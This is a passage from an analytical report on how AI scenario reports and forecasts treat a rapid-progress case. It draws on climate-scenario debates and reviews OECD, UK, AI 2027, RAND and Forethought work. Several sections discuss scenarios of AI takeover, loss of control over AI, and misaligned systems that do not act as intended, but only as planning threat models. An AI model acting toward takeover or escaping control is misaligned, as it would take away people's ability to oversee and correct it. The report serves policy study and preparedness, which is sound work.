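If the experts can't agree on any limits for p, the total could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, the two estimates the planner started with. It's then better to publish the forecast for continued progress and report the rapid case separately, as a storyline. The storyline can still include numbers. *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK* (Arnell, 2025) gives indicative figures for six climate storylines outside the usual range, including volcanic eruptions and changes in ocean circulation.

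Separate reporting also makes sense when the two futures call for different measures. Damage from many ordinary criminals and damage from one stolen model could each have a 10% chance, but better fraud detection would do little about the stolen model. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) similarly notes that when a band runs from the lowest to the highest projection, readers can't tell whether its width comes from a one-off shock, a different storyline or uncertainty about how the system works.

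The drawback is that a finance ministry can't work out how much to spend from a storyline without a probability. The screening step in the new H++ framework reduces this problem, because if a decision would be the same even in the most extreme storyline, nobody needs to argue about how likely that storyline is.

### Schneider against Grübler and Nakićenović

In 2001, climate researchers argued publicly about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The year before, the IPCC had published 40 emissions scenarios without assigning them probabilities, grouped around four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. It then projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100 across those scenarios.

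The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policy makers could not tell whether warming of 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one. He argued that if experts gave no probabilities, users would make up their own, which would be less well informed. Users might treat all the scenarios as equally likely, and the danger would then seem smaller if more of the scenarios happened to be mild.

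Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain future* (2001). They argued that natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements. But nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to see how often societies choose coal. They worried that experts' guesses would look more scientific than they were and hide the uncertainty.

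Other researchers soon supplied the missing probabilities. In a 2001 paper, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper assumed that the scenarios were equally likely and found a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. This range excludes the much-quoted 5.8°C, but it depends on an assumption that the scenario developers had not made.

The IPCC has since compromised by giving probabilities for how the climate would respond to a given level of emissions, but not for the emissions themselves. Some climate scientists now want to limit the use of probabilities further. *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* argues that probabilities can create an "illusion of objectivity" even for physical questions, when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than chance. Schneider's reply still applies, since someone deciding how high to build a sea wall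 has to judge the odds even if no scientist has done so.

A rapid AI jump raises both kinds of question. Experiments could help to show whether twice as many AI researchers would make twice as much progress, since that depends on how research works. Whether a company would pause after an alarming test result depends on people, who might also act differently after reading the forecast. A planner could follow the IPCC and ask forecasters for the chance of a jump under stated policies, such as no deliberate slowdown, without asking how likely those policies are. In its forecast dates, the AI Futures Project already assumes that nobody slows development by much.

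### The misreading of RCP8.5

RCP8.5 is a very high emissions pathway, one of a set that researchers designed around 2010 for climate models. It assumes that there is no climate policy and that coal use grows about fivefold by 2100. Its designers did not assign it a probability, and many researchers, officials and journalists came to describe it as "business as usual".

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). They wrote that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, not RCP8.5's roughly 5°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that the scenario remained useful for planning up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters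 answered that the match was partly a coincidence, because higher emissions from land use had made up for lower ones from fossil fuels.

Later evidence supports the critics' view of what to expect by 2100. UK Climate Risk's *State of the Climate* cites a 2025 United Nations estimate that current policies give a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2.8°C. Kopp and colleagues also consider it improbable that emissions will be as high as in the successor to RCP8.5. But an improbable pathway can still be a good stress test if readers know it isn't being used as a forecast.

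Readers can mistake a percentile within a scenario for an overall probability. England's Environment Agency takes its sea-level allowances from the 70th and 95th percentiles under RCP8.5. If emissions that high had a 10% chance, and lower emissions could not raise the sea as much, the chance of exceeding the 95th percentile would be 0.5%, not 5%. The agency's choice may still be sensible, because the projections don't cover the full range of possible ice loss, which makes the real chance higher.

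Publishing the expected path next to the extreme one should make this mistake less likely. AlphaGalileo's *Urgent cuts to global greenhouse gas emissions needed* describes a 2026 study of UK flooding that used one storyline consistent with current emissions pledges and another, a "reasonable worst case", in which the Antarctic ice sheet collapses. AI planners may need to do the same. thezvi worries that people now treat a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 as the baseline, much as Hausfather and Peters complained that people treated RCP8.5.

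### How readers respond to scenarios

The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed story more likely than an event that the story includes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), describe a 1982 test of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although the second outcome can't happen without the first.

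A storyline about a rapid jump could inflate readers' estimates in the same way, since it has to specify who built the model, what went wrong and when. But people also tend to underestimate dangers they have never experienced. A vivid account may correct that error or push readers too far the other way, and a planner can't easily tell which when nobody knows the true probability.

New York's experience suggests that storylines can change cheap decisions more easily than expensive ones. From 1995 onward, studies showed in detail how a hurricane could flood the city's transport system, and later ones simulated particular storms. The city still opened a roughly $550 million subway station at South Ferry in 2009 without substantial flood protection, and Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. But the transit authority knew which tunnels were likely to flood and removed signal equipment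 from them before the storm. Shepherd and colleagues think this may have allowed most of the subway to restart within a week instead of a month. Nobody knows what the authority would have done with only a table of flood probabilities.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. One group used software that showed best-estimate probabilities, and the other used a version that showed alternative scenarios. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones.

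This result supports using storylines if planners want robust choices, but not if the worst case is badly wrong, because people would presumably still pay to avoid it. The experiment also compared scenarios with forecasts, so it doesn't show how people choose when they see both, as readers of the IPCC's tables now do.

*Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* reports a less encouraging result from a test that did give people scenarios. Participants estimated demand for products and decided how much to make. Best-case and worst-case scenarios worsened their production decisions and did not reduce their overconfidence. Participants seemed to discount whichever scenario conflicted with the latest sales figures, and so read too much into random changes.

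There is little other evidence. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions, while the third found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded. None of this work is about AI, but the demand experiment suggests a particular risk for AI planners, who see new benchmark scores every few weeks. They may dismiss the rapid scenario after a quiet month and the slow one after a record score.

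## How do AI scenario reports treat the rapid case?

Several organisations have published reports with scenarios for AI up to about 2030, and nearly all of these reports include a rapid case. A planner who uses a report needs to know how likely its writers think the rapid case is and which decision that case bears on. None of the best-known reports fully provides both pieces of information.

### Building scenarios from parts

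In February 2026, the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues sort scenarios into four classes by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed experts, reviewed research and extrapolated trends, then scored AI in each class from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four.

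The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses these scenarios in its outlook to 2030. Bengio and the report's writing team also advised the OECD, so a planner shouldn't count the two reports as independent opinions.

The UK's Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that officials developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. For the earlier scenarios, they chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13.

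The June 2026 update uses the same method with six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Officials separated job losses from adoption because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. They also rewrote all the evidence because AI had changed so much, citing METR's time horizon, which grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

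The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar technique to develop the five scenarios in *The future of AI*. CFG narrowed 25 factors to nine and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. Its researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. Each of the five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) has two endings.

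### What the rapid case contains

In the OECD's accelerating class of scenarios, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities and can pursue broad strategic goals, revising them when circumstances change, though robots still mostly lag behind human workers. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, which goes further, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the economy grows substantially and many people lose their jobs. Developers neglect safety as they race each other, and AI systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks.

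Both reports define the rapid case mainly by what AI can do in 2030, so readers can't tell how suddenly AI reaches that level. A regulator would need to know this to decide how often companies must report.

CFG considered measuring suddenness by whether a leading developer goes from automating half its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of its nine main factors because it thought a sudden jump would mainly make AI harder to align with its developer's goals. Its scenarios still proceed year by year, with estimates of computing power and research automation, so readers can follow the order of events.

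The rapid case also depends on what counts as normal progress, which changes quickly. Using information up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues expect that, if progress continues, AI in 2030 will complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. But even the slowest of METR's three trends reaches four-week tasks by February 2028. The comparison is loose, because METR measures software tasks at a 50% success rate and the OECD's own chart uses 80%. Still, a planner who took "progress continues" to mean the current trend might underestimate how fast AI will improve.

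The UK report has two scenarios in which AI progress slows, two in which it continues, and only one, Take-Off, in which it becomes rapid. Take-Off combines very capable AI with poor security, weak international cooperation and widespread job losses, so a department whose plan fails in it can't tell whether the pace of progress or the lack of cooperation caused the failure. The department could find out by writing a second version with the same capabilities but better cooperation, and testing the plan against that. The Government Office for Science encourages departments to write their own narratives and provides a separate summary of the capabilities for this purpose.

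### AI 2027 and its model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a single detailed story and published a quantitative forecast to support it. They aimed to predict what would happen rather than cover a range of possibilities. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would come next, then scrapped the draft and wrote it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

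In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In early 2027 it builds AI that can do all its coding, which speeds up its research, and superintelligence follows the same year. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and humanity's survival depends on what the government does.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which starts at 15 minutes and initially doubles every 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to the doubling time staying constant and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

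Nikola Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while Eli Lifland estimated 10 years. The table shows how long each version takes to reach these horizons, assuming 2,000 working hours per year. It leaves out a further adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
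| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's. Meeting it takes 28 months longer if the doubling time is constant, but only about eight months longer if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In that case the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting length.

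*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, objects to this structure. The 10% figure strongly affects the result, but the original model included no uncertainty about it. When another reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

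The forecasters preferred their second method, which starts by estimating when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills. It then adds time for the abilities the test doesn't measure. titotal found that the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the curve they had fitted to past RE-Bench scores. A widely shared graph of the supposed forecast didn't come from the model.

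titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's data. They matched the past almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other only a few months. METR had just 11 data points, too few to show which curve was right.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication, accepted several of its points and revised the model. His median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model. He still considered it the least bad timelines model available.

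The criticisms show that the model's dates came largely from the forecasters' own judgement. A planner should therefore treat the dates as the opinions of a few skilled forecasters (Lifland ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard), not as a separate calculation that confirms those opinions. The criticisms weaken this argument for an early date, but they are not evidence that a rapid jump will come late or is unlikely.

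### A story set in the most likely year

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By the time they published, it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives a median of 2033 for FutureSearch, a forecasting group that also contributed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast.

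The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year. The mode can be well before the median when the later possibilities are spread over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | All later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 14% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 50% |

If no later year has more than a 7% chance of being the year AGI arrives, 2027 is the most likely year and the median is the end of 2030. A story set in 2027 is therefore set in the most likely year, even though there is a 78% chance that AGI arrives later.

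Kokotajlo and Lifland's team had a reasonable case for writing it this way. A concrete story draws attention to questions that a probability distribution doesn't raise, and readers can check its predictions years later. Moving everything back a year would have taken a lot of work and, in the team's view, changed few of the implications. A delay may indeed matter little to an emergency planner who wants to know who would be in charge during a crisis. But a funder deciding whether to pay for doctoral programmes might choose differently if AGI were expected in 2033 instead of 2027.

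Choosing the most likely next event at every step can also make a story too fast. If each of a project's ten steps has a 10% chance of a long delay, the most likely outcome at every step is no delay, but the chance of at least one delay is about 65%. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team should perhaps have included more surprising events. Any particular surprise would have been very unlikely, though, and would have given critics something to attack.

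Many journalists took 2027 as a firm prediction. In early 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the story's modal year, 2027, with the team's later medians. This exaggerated the change: Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years, from 2028 to December 2030, but counting from 2027 gives a delay of nearly four. The team acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

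Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027. A year later, after METR's report on Anthropic, his group's forecasts were again close to the scenario's timing. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, though as a co-author of AI 2027 he is not a neutral judge. Success on that prediction is also weak evidence for the later part of the scenario, in which AI enormously speeds up its own development within months.

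### Plan A and RAND's games

*AI 2027* makes no recommendations. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls Plan A and describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that secretly trained AI on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore can't last forever, and it might also collapse for political reasons, as arms control treaties have. The scenario assumes that the United States makes good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests.

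Alexander presents Plan A as a minimum standard for other proposals. A politician who wants to ban data centres or race China should be able to explain what that would lead to and why it would be better than Plan A. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the alternatives the group sketched, including sabotaging China's AI projects, racing at full speed and stopping indefinitely.

Plan A is closely tied to a decision, but a sceptic can't use it to work out whether a ten-year delay is worthwhile. In its story, superintelligence would come in 2030 without the agreement, and the benefits of the delay depend on how likely that is. Smaller parts of the plan are easier to assess. For example, Alexander expects the technology for inspecting data centres to take one to two years to prepare. A government that wants the option of such an agreement in 2029 would therefore have to start funding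 the technology by 2028 at the latest, perhaps before it knows whether a jump is coming.

In RAND's "Day After" games, players decide how to respond in the middle of a crisis. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations, though the published reports cover fewer. One report draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, with five scenarios, including a cyberattack and an energy crisis in Europe. Another, *Infinite Potential* (2026), covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. These used two scenarios, lasted two hours and usually had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. One scenario appears in both reports, so some games may be counted twice.

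Three other reports in the *Infinite Potential* series each cover a single scenario. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten games with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four games about a robot insurgency.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six games. Each began with intelligence that China was spending $200 billion to build AGI within a year. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding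 with China.

In the economic games, players in nearly every session expected job losses to outpace retraining and unemployment support. They also worried that tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose, and that a few AI companies might become as powerful as governments. RAND recommends that governments develop the ability to test advanced AI themselves and authorise emergency spending in advance.

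These results show what participants thought governments lacked. RAND chose the crises before anyone played, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely those crises are. In the scenarios, AGI also develops faster than governments can respond, so it isn't surprising that players found governments unprepared. And when players ask for a new capability in a two-hour game, they don't have to cut another budget to pay for it.

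### Should a report give a probability?

| Report | How likely is the rapid case? | Which decision does it bear on? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | "Plausible", with no probability | Background for policy in general |
| UK (Government Office for Science) | Outside the report's scope | Whatever policy a department tests against it |
| CFG | No probability | General lessons, such as the need for stronger cybersecurity |
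| AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Roughly 20% for its pace, according to one co-author | None recommended |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The story assumes it, unless governments act | Whether to seek a US–China agreement |
| RAND games | Players take the crisis as given | How to respond, and what to prepare |

Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because the future of AI was too uncertain and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. But experts can express low confidence as a wide range of probabilities. If those experts had put the chance of accelerating progress at 5% to 40%, a planner could still have approved any measure with a break-even probability below 5%.

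Officials couldn't divide 100% probability among the five UK scenarios, because the real future could combine parts of several or move from one to another. The scenarios also assume no new UK government action, though there will presumably be some. These problems apply to the detailed stories, but forecasters could still estimate the chances that AI progress will have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, assuming UK policy stays the same.

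CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about every scenario and the decisions that could lead to it. Readers may well skip a scenario marked "5%". The fishery experiment gives some support to CFG's decision, since scenarios led to more robust choices there than probabilities did.

Without probabilities, though, readers may treat the scenarios as equally likely, as Schneider feared they would with the IPCC's. The rapid case would then have a 25% chance in the OECD's report and 20% in the UK's. In CFG's, it would have a 20% chance if readers counted only Take-off, and 40% if they added Arms Race, in which AI also automates AI research. None of these figures is a valid estimate, because the organisations didn't choose their scenarios to be equally likely. CFG, for instance, left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale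 misuse, and said that this was not because they were unlikely.

When the press covered AI 2027, one prominent year misled readers, while the medians that would have corrected it were in footnotes and supplements. The UK government could still use numbers and avoid this problem by leaving its five stories without probabilities and publishing a range of outside forecasts for the three capability trajectories beside them. Departments could test their plans against Take-Off without arguing about its likelihood, and the Treasury could consult the forecasts when a department asked for money.

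## How much do AI plans change when the rapid case is left out?

A planner can find out what the rapid case adds to a plan by deleting that case and seeing which decisions change. In the payoff table for the invented government, deleting it changed the choice from preparing to waiting. Real plans contain many decisions, and some would stay the same.

### Measures that don't depend on the timeline

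Sarma and colleagues sort policies into two groups. Robust measures are worth having whether AI transforms society in 2030, in 2050 or through some entirely different technology. For governments, they include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent measures make sense only on some forecasts. They include strict near-term safety requirements, which fit a forecast of rapid AI progress, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which fits a slower one.

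People who agree that a measure is robust can still disagree about its size and timing. A sceptic and a worried forecaster may both want a government team that can test AI models, but the sceptic might hire 20 people over five years and the forecaster 200 by next summer. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They advise governments to start immediately with whatever they can do quickly.

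| Decision | With the rapid case | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Name a lead agency for an AI crisis | Now | Now |
| Build a team to test AI models | Hire quickly, even at a high cost per person | Build up over several years |
| Secure unreleased models | Protect against a foreign state before the next training run | Match protection to current capabilities |
| Impose strict safety requirements | Before dangerous capabilities appear | After evidence of harm |
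| Expand unemployment support | Set up the payment system in advance | Adjust as job losses appear |
| Fund doctoral programmes | Discount for students who graduate too late | Judge on ordinary merits |

Sarma and colleagues want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a government being surprised by a dangerous capability is far worse than starting a testing programme too early. Job policy can follow observed job losses, but setting up the systems for paying people takes years of legislative work. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

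Their advice on security rests on a common argument that being unprepared is worse than preparing too early. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it takes until 2050, early preparation will still have produced trained staff and testing centres.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this argument. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Hasty rules can favour large companies over startups, hold back open-source developers and block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can measure how much research they prevent. The argument also sets no limit on safety spending, because an advocate can defend any extra dollar by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

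The argument is strongest for measures that create something of lasting use, such as a testing team, and much weaker for restrictions, which can have serious drawbacks even if no jump comes.

### A pilot with 13 capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues asked more systematically which government capabilities various AI crises would require. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class, they varied three yes-or-no features and aimed for one scenario per combination, or eight in total per class.

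A capability in their scheme pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system's deployment. The team listed 65 but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

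The team ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly and has no severe side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only the scenarios in which a capability changes the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions did so in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployment did so in 32%, the highest share.

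Existential scenarios, those that threaten humanity's survival, added only four of the 13 capabilities on the list: containment of computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. Lesser global catastrophes already required the other nine, so a planner who left out the existential scenarios would keep them.

The division may be less clear than it looks. The team classed seven scenarios as existential, but cutting off deployment scored 32%, which means it was decisive in at least eight. At least one of those was therefore not classed as existential. It may have been a cyber scenario, since the team had not yet rated the severity of those.

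The stable ranking also doesn't show that the rapid case is unimportant. All the rules use the same crisis scenarios, so comparing the rules shows whether a government's attitude to risk changes its priorities, not whether the speed of AI progress does. The crisis scenarios also lean towards rapid progress. Each fits at least two of the British government's five scenarios for 2030, but only 14% fit Slow Burn, in which AI develops more gradually. Crises drawn mainly from slow futures might produce a different ranking.

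The pilot's design would allow a more direct test. In the loss-of-control class, one of the three features is whether AI has already begun to improve itself recursively, so four of the eight planned scenarios include something close to the rapid case. Mengesha and colleagues don't report how these compare with the other four. The comparison would only be suggestive, because it would rest on few scenarios and on ratings from the research team alone, but an expert panel could repeat it with more scenarios.

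The need to prepare was greatest for the threats that people most often associate with a jump. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological and 36% for cyber threats. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check that it has working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps would cost very little.

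### Which future should researchers and funders plan for?

People who want to reduce the risks of AI also have to decide which future to work on, since a year of effort may achieve more in some futures than in others. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares short, medium and long timelines, in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045 respectively. Its authors expect capability to grow faster after automation if automation comes early.

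A common reason for focusing on short timelines is that they would make an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, more likely and leave fewer people working to prevent it. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Its two authors each estimated the chances of four other things going right, assuming no takeover, and multiplied them.

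| Chance, given that the rows above went well | Author 1: 2027 | Author 1: 2035 | Author 2: 2027 | Author 2: 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values in power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People revise and reconcile their values well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
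| Relative value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The authors' estimates of how good each future would be differ by a factor of four or five, but both rate the 2035 future as better, by 29% and 54%. So cutting the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

Forethought thinks researchers and policy specialists who already know the field may well manage this, because they can start today. It doubts that funders can, because spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time. Slower progress would let funders set up new organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI researchers, so Forethought suggests they focus on timelines closer to 2035. For people trying to make the future better if no takeover happens, it tentatively recommends 2045, because a takeover is then less likely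 to undo their work.

Forethought says short timelines score worse mainly because of extreme concentration of power. In its table, though, most of the difference comes from the rows about values, whose figures one author calls "illegible guesses". Those figures partly reflect concentrated power, since a smaller ruling group is less likely to include people with good values. Long timelines score badly mostly because the authors expect China to have more influence by then and think authoritarian control would make the future worse. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first.

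The comparison also leaves out how likely each timeline is. If the 2027 and 2035 worlds are equally likely, a funder needs to reduce risk 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 world as in the 2035 world to prefer focusing on 2027. If the 2035 world is five times as likely, the funder needs to reduce risk roughly six to eight times as much.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues against picking any single timeline. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He recommends that governments hedge more against early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it. By 2035, the leading companies and the chip supply could be different, and the public could be much angrier. Work tailored to today's politics would then lose much of its value, while a new research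 field or organisation would have had time to grow.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

Ryan Greenblatt replied under the essay that most people should focus on short timelines. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks short timelines are riskier and easier to plan for, because less will have changed. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to hold up better if timelines turn out to be long than work aimed at long timelines would if they turn out to be short.

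Their probabilities alone make a measurable difference to a funder who has to choose between a five-year project and one that delivers almost immediately.

| Chance that AI arrives before the five-year project pays off | Value left | How much better it must be than the quick one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no early arrival) | 100% | Any amount |
| 20% (Ord) | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 50% | 2 times |

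The comparison is rough, because Greenblatt's milestone would probably come before Ord's. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so many long projects would still be worth doing even under Greenblatt's probabilities. That is less likely if Greenblatt is also right that work done now has more effect in a short timeline. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should go into improving futures without a takeover, where long timelines may offer more.

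If AI comes late, the harm done by short-timeline work depends on the kind of work. A study of how to contain a misbehaving model would still be useful in 2040. But a company that expects powerful AI soon might try to build it first, to make sure it is built safely. If the company was wrong about the date, it would have helped to bring the danger forward.

### How much spending could the risk justify?

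Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's national income per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount would be about 5% of GDP a year, assuming the spending removed the whole risk. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

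His model then allows for spending that removes only part of the risk. For small amounts, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately:

s ≈ φ · δ · V − 1/(ξT)

Here δ (delta) is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, and φ (phi) is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 120 years of income after discounting. T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

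In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it can be removed, ξ is 0.5 and T is ten years. The formula gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40% of GDP, which is too large for the approximation to hold. The full model gives 15.8%. Halving the risk to 0.5% lowers this to 8.3%, and when the risk is below about 0.24%, the best amount to spend is zero. Across many random combinations of inputs, the best amount averages more than 8% of GDP, without counting any benefit to future generations.

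These figures look too high given the value Jones himself places on a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. On the baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk of death from 1% to about 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the benefit in years of income but to count ten years of spending as one. If the model counts all ten, justifying the same spending requires ten times as much risk.

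| Extinction risk without spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Same equation, charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Risks that high would justify very large spending even after the correction, but the risk in his more cautious baseline would not.

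The rapid case can determine the recommended spending under Jones's equation. Suppose that only a rapid jump could cause extinction, and that it would do so one time in ten. Across the five forecasts combined earlier, the median chance of a rapid jump is 2% and the mean is 10.6%, so the extinction risk is 0.2% with the median and about 1% with the mean. The recommended spending is then zero with the median and about 16% of GDP with the mean. If the full ten years of cost are counted, it is zero in both cases and becomes positive only when the chance of a jump exceeds about 24%.

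The effectiveness of the spending matters as much as the probability. In Jones's equation, even a 1% risk justifies no spending if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk. Nobody has data on how effective the spending would be. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, called Jones's paper "admirably bold" but stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs. Jones says he can't name the exact right number, according to Gilson (2026).

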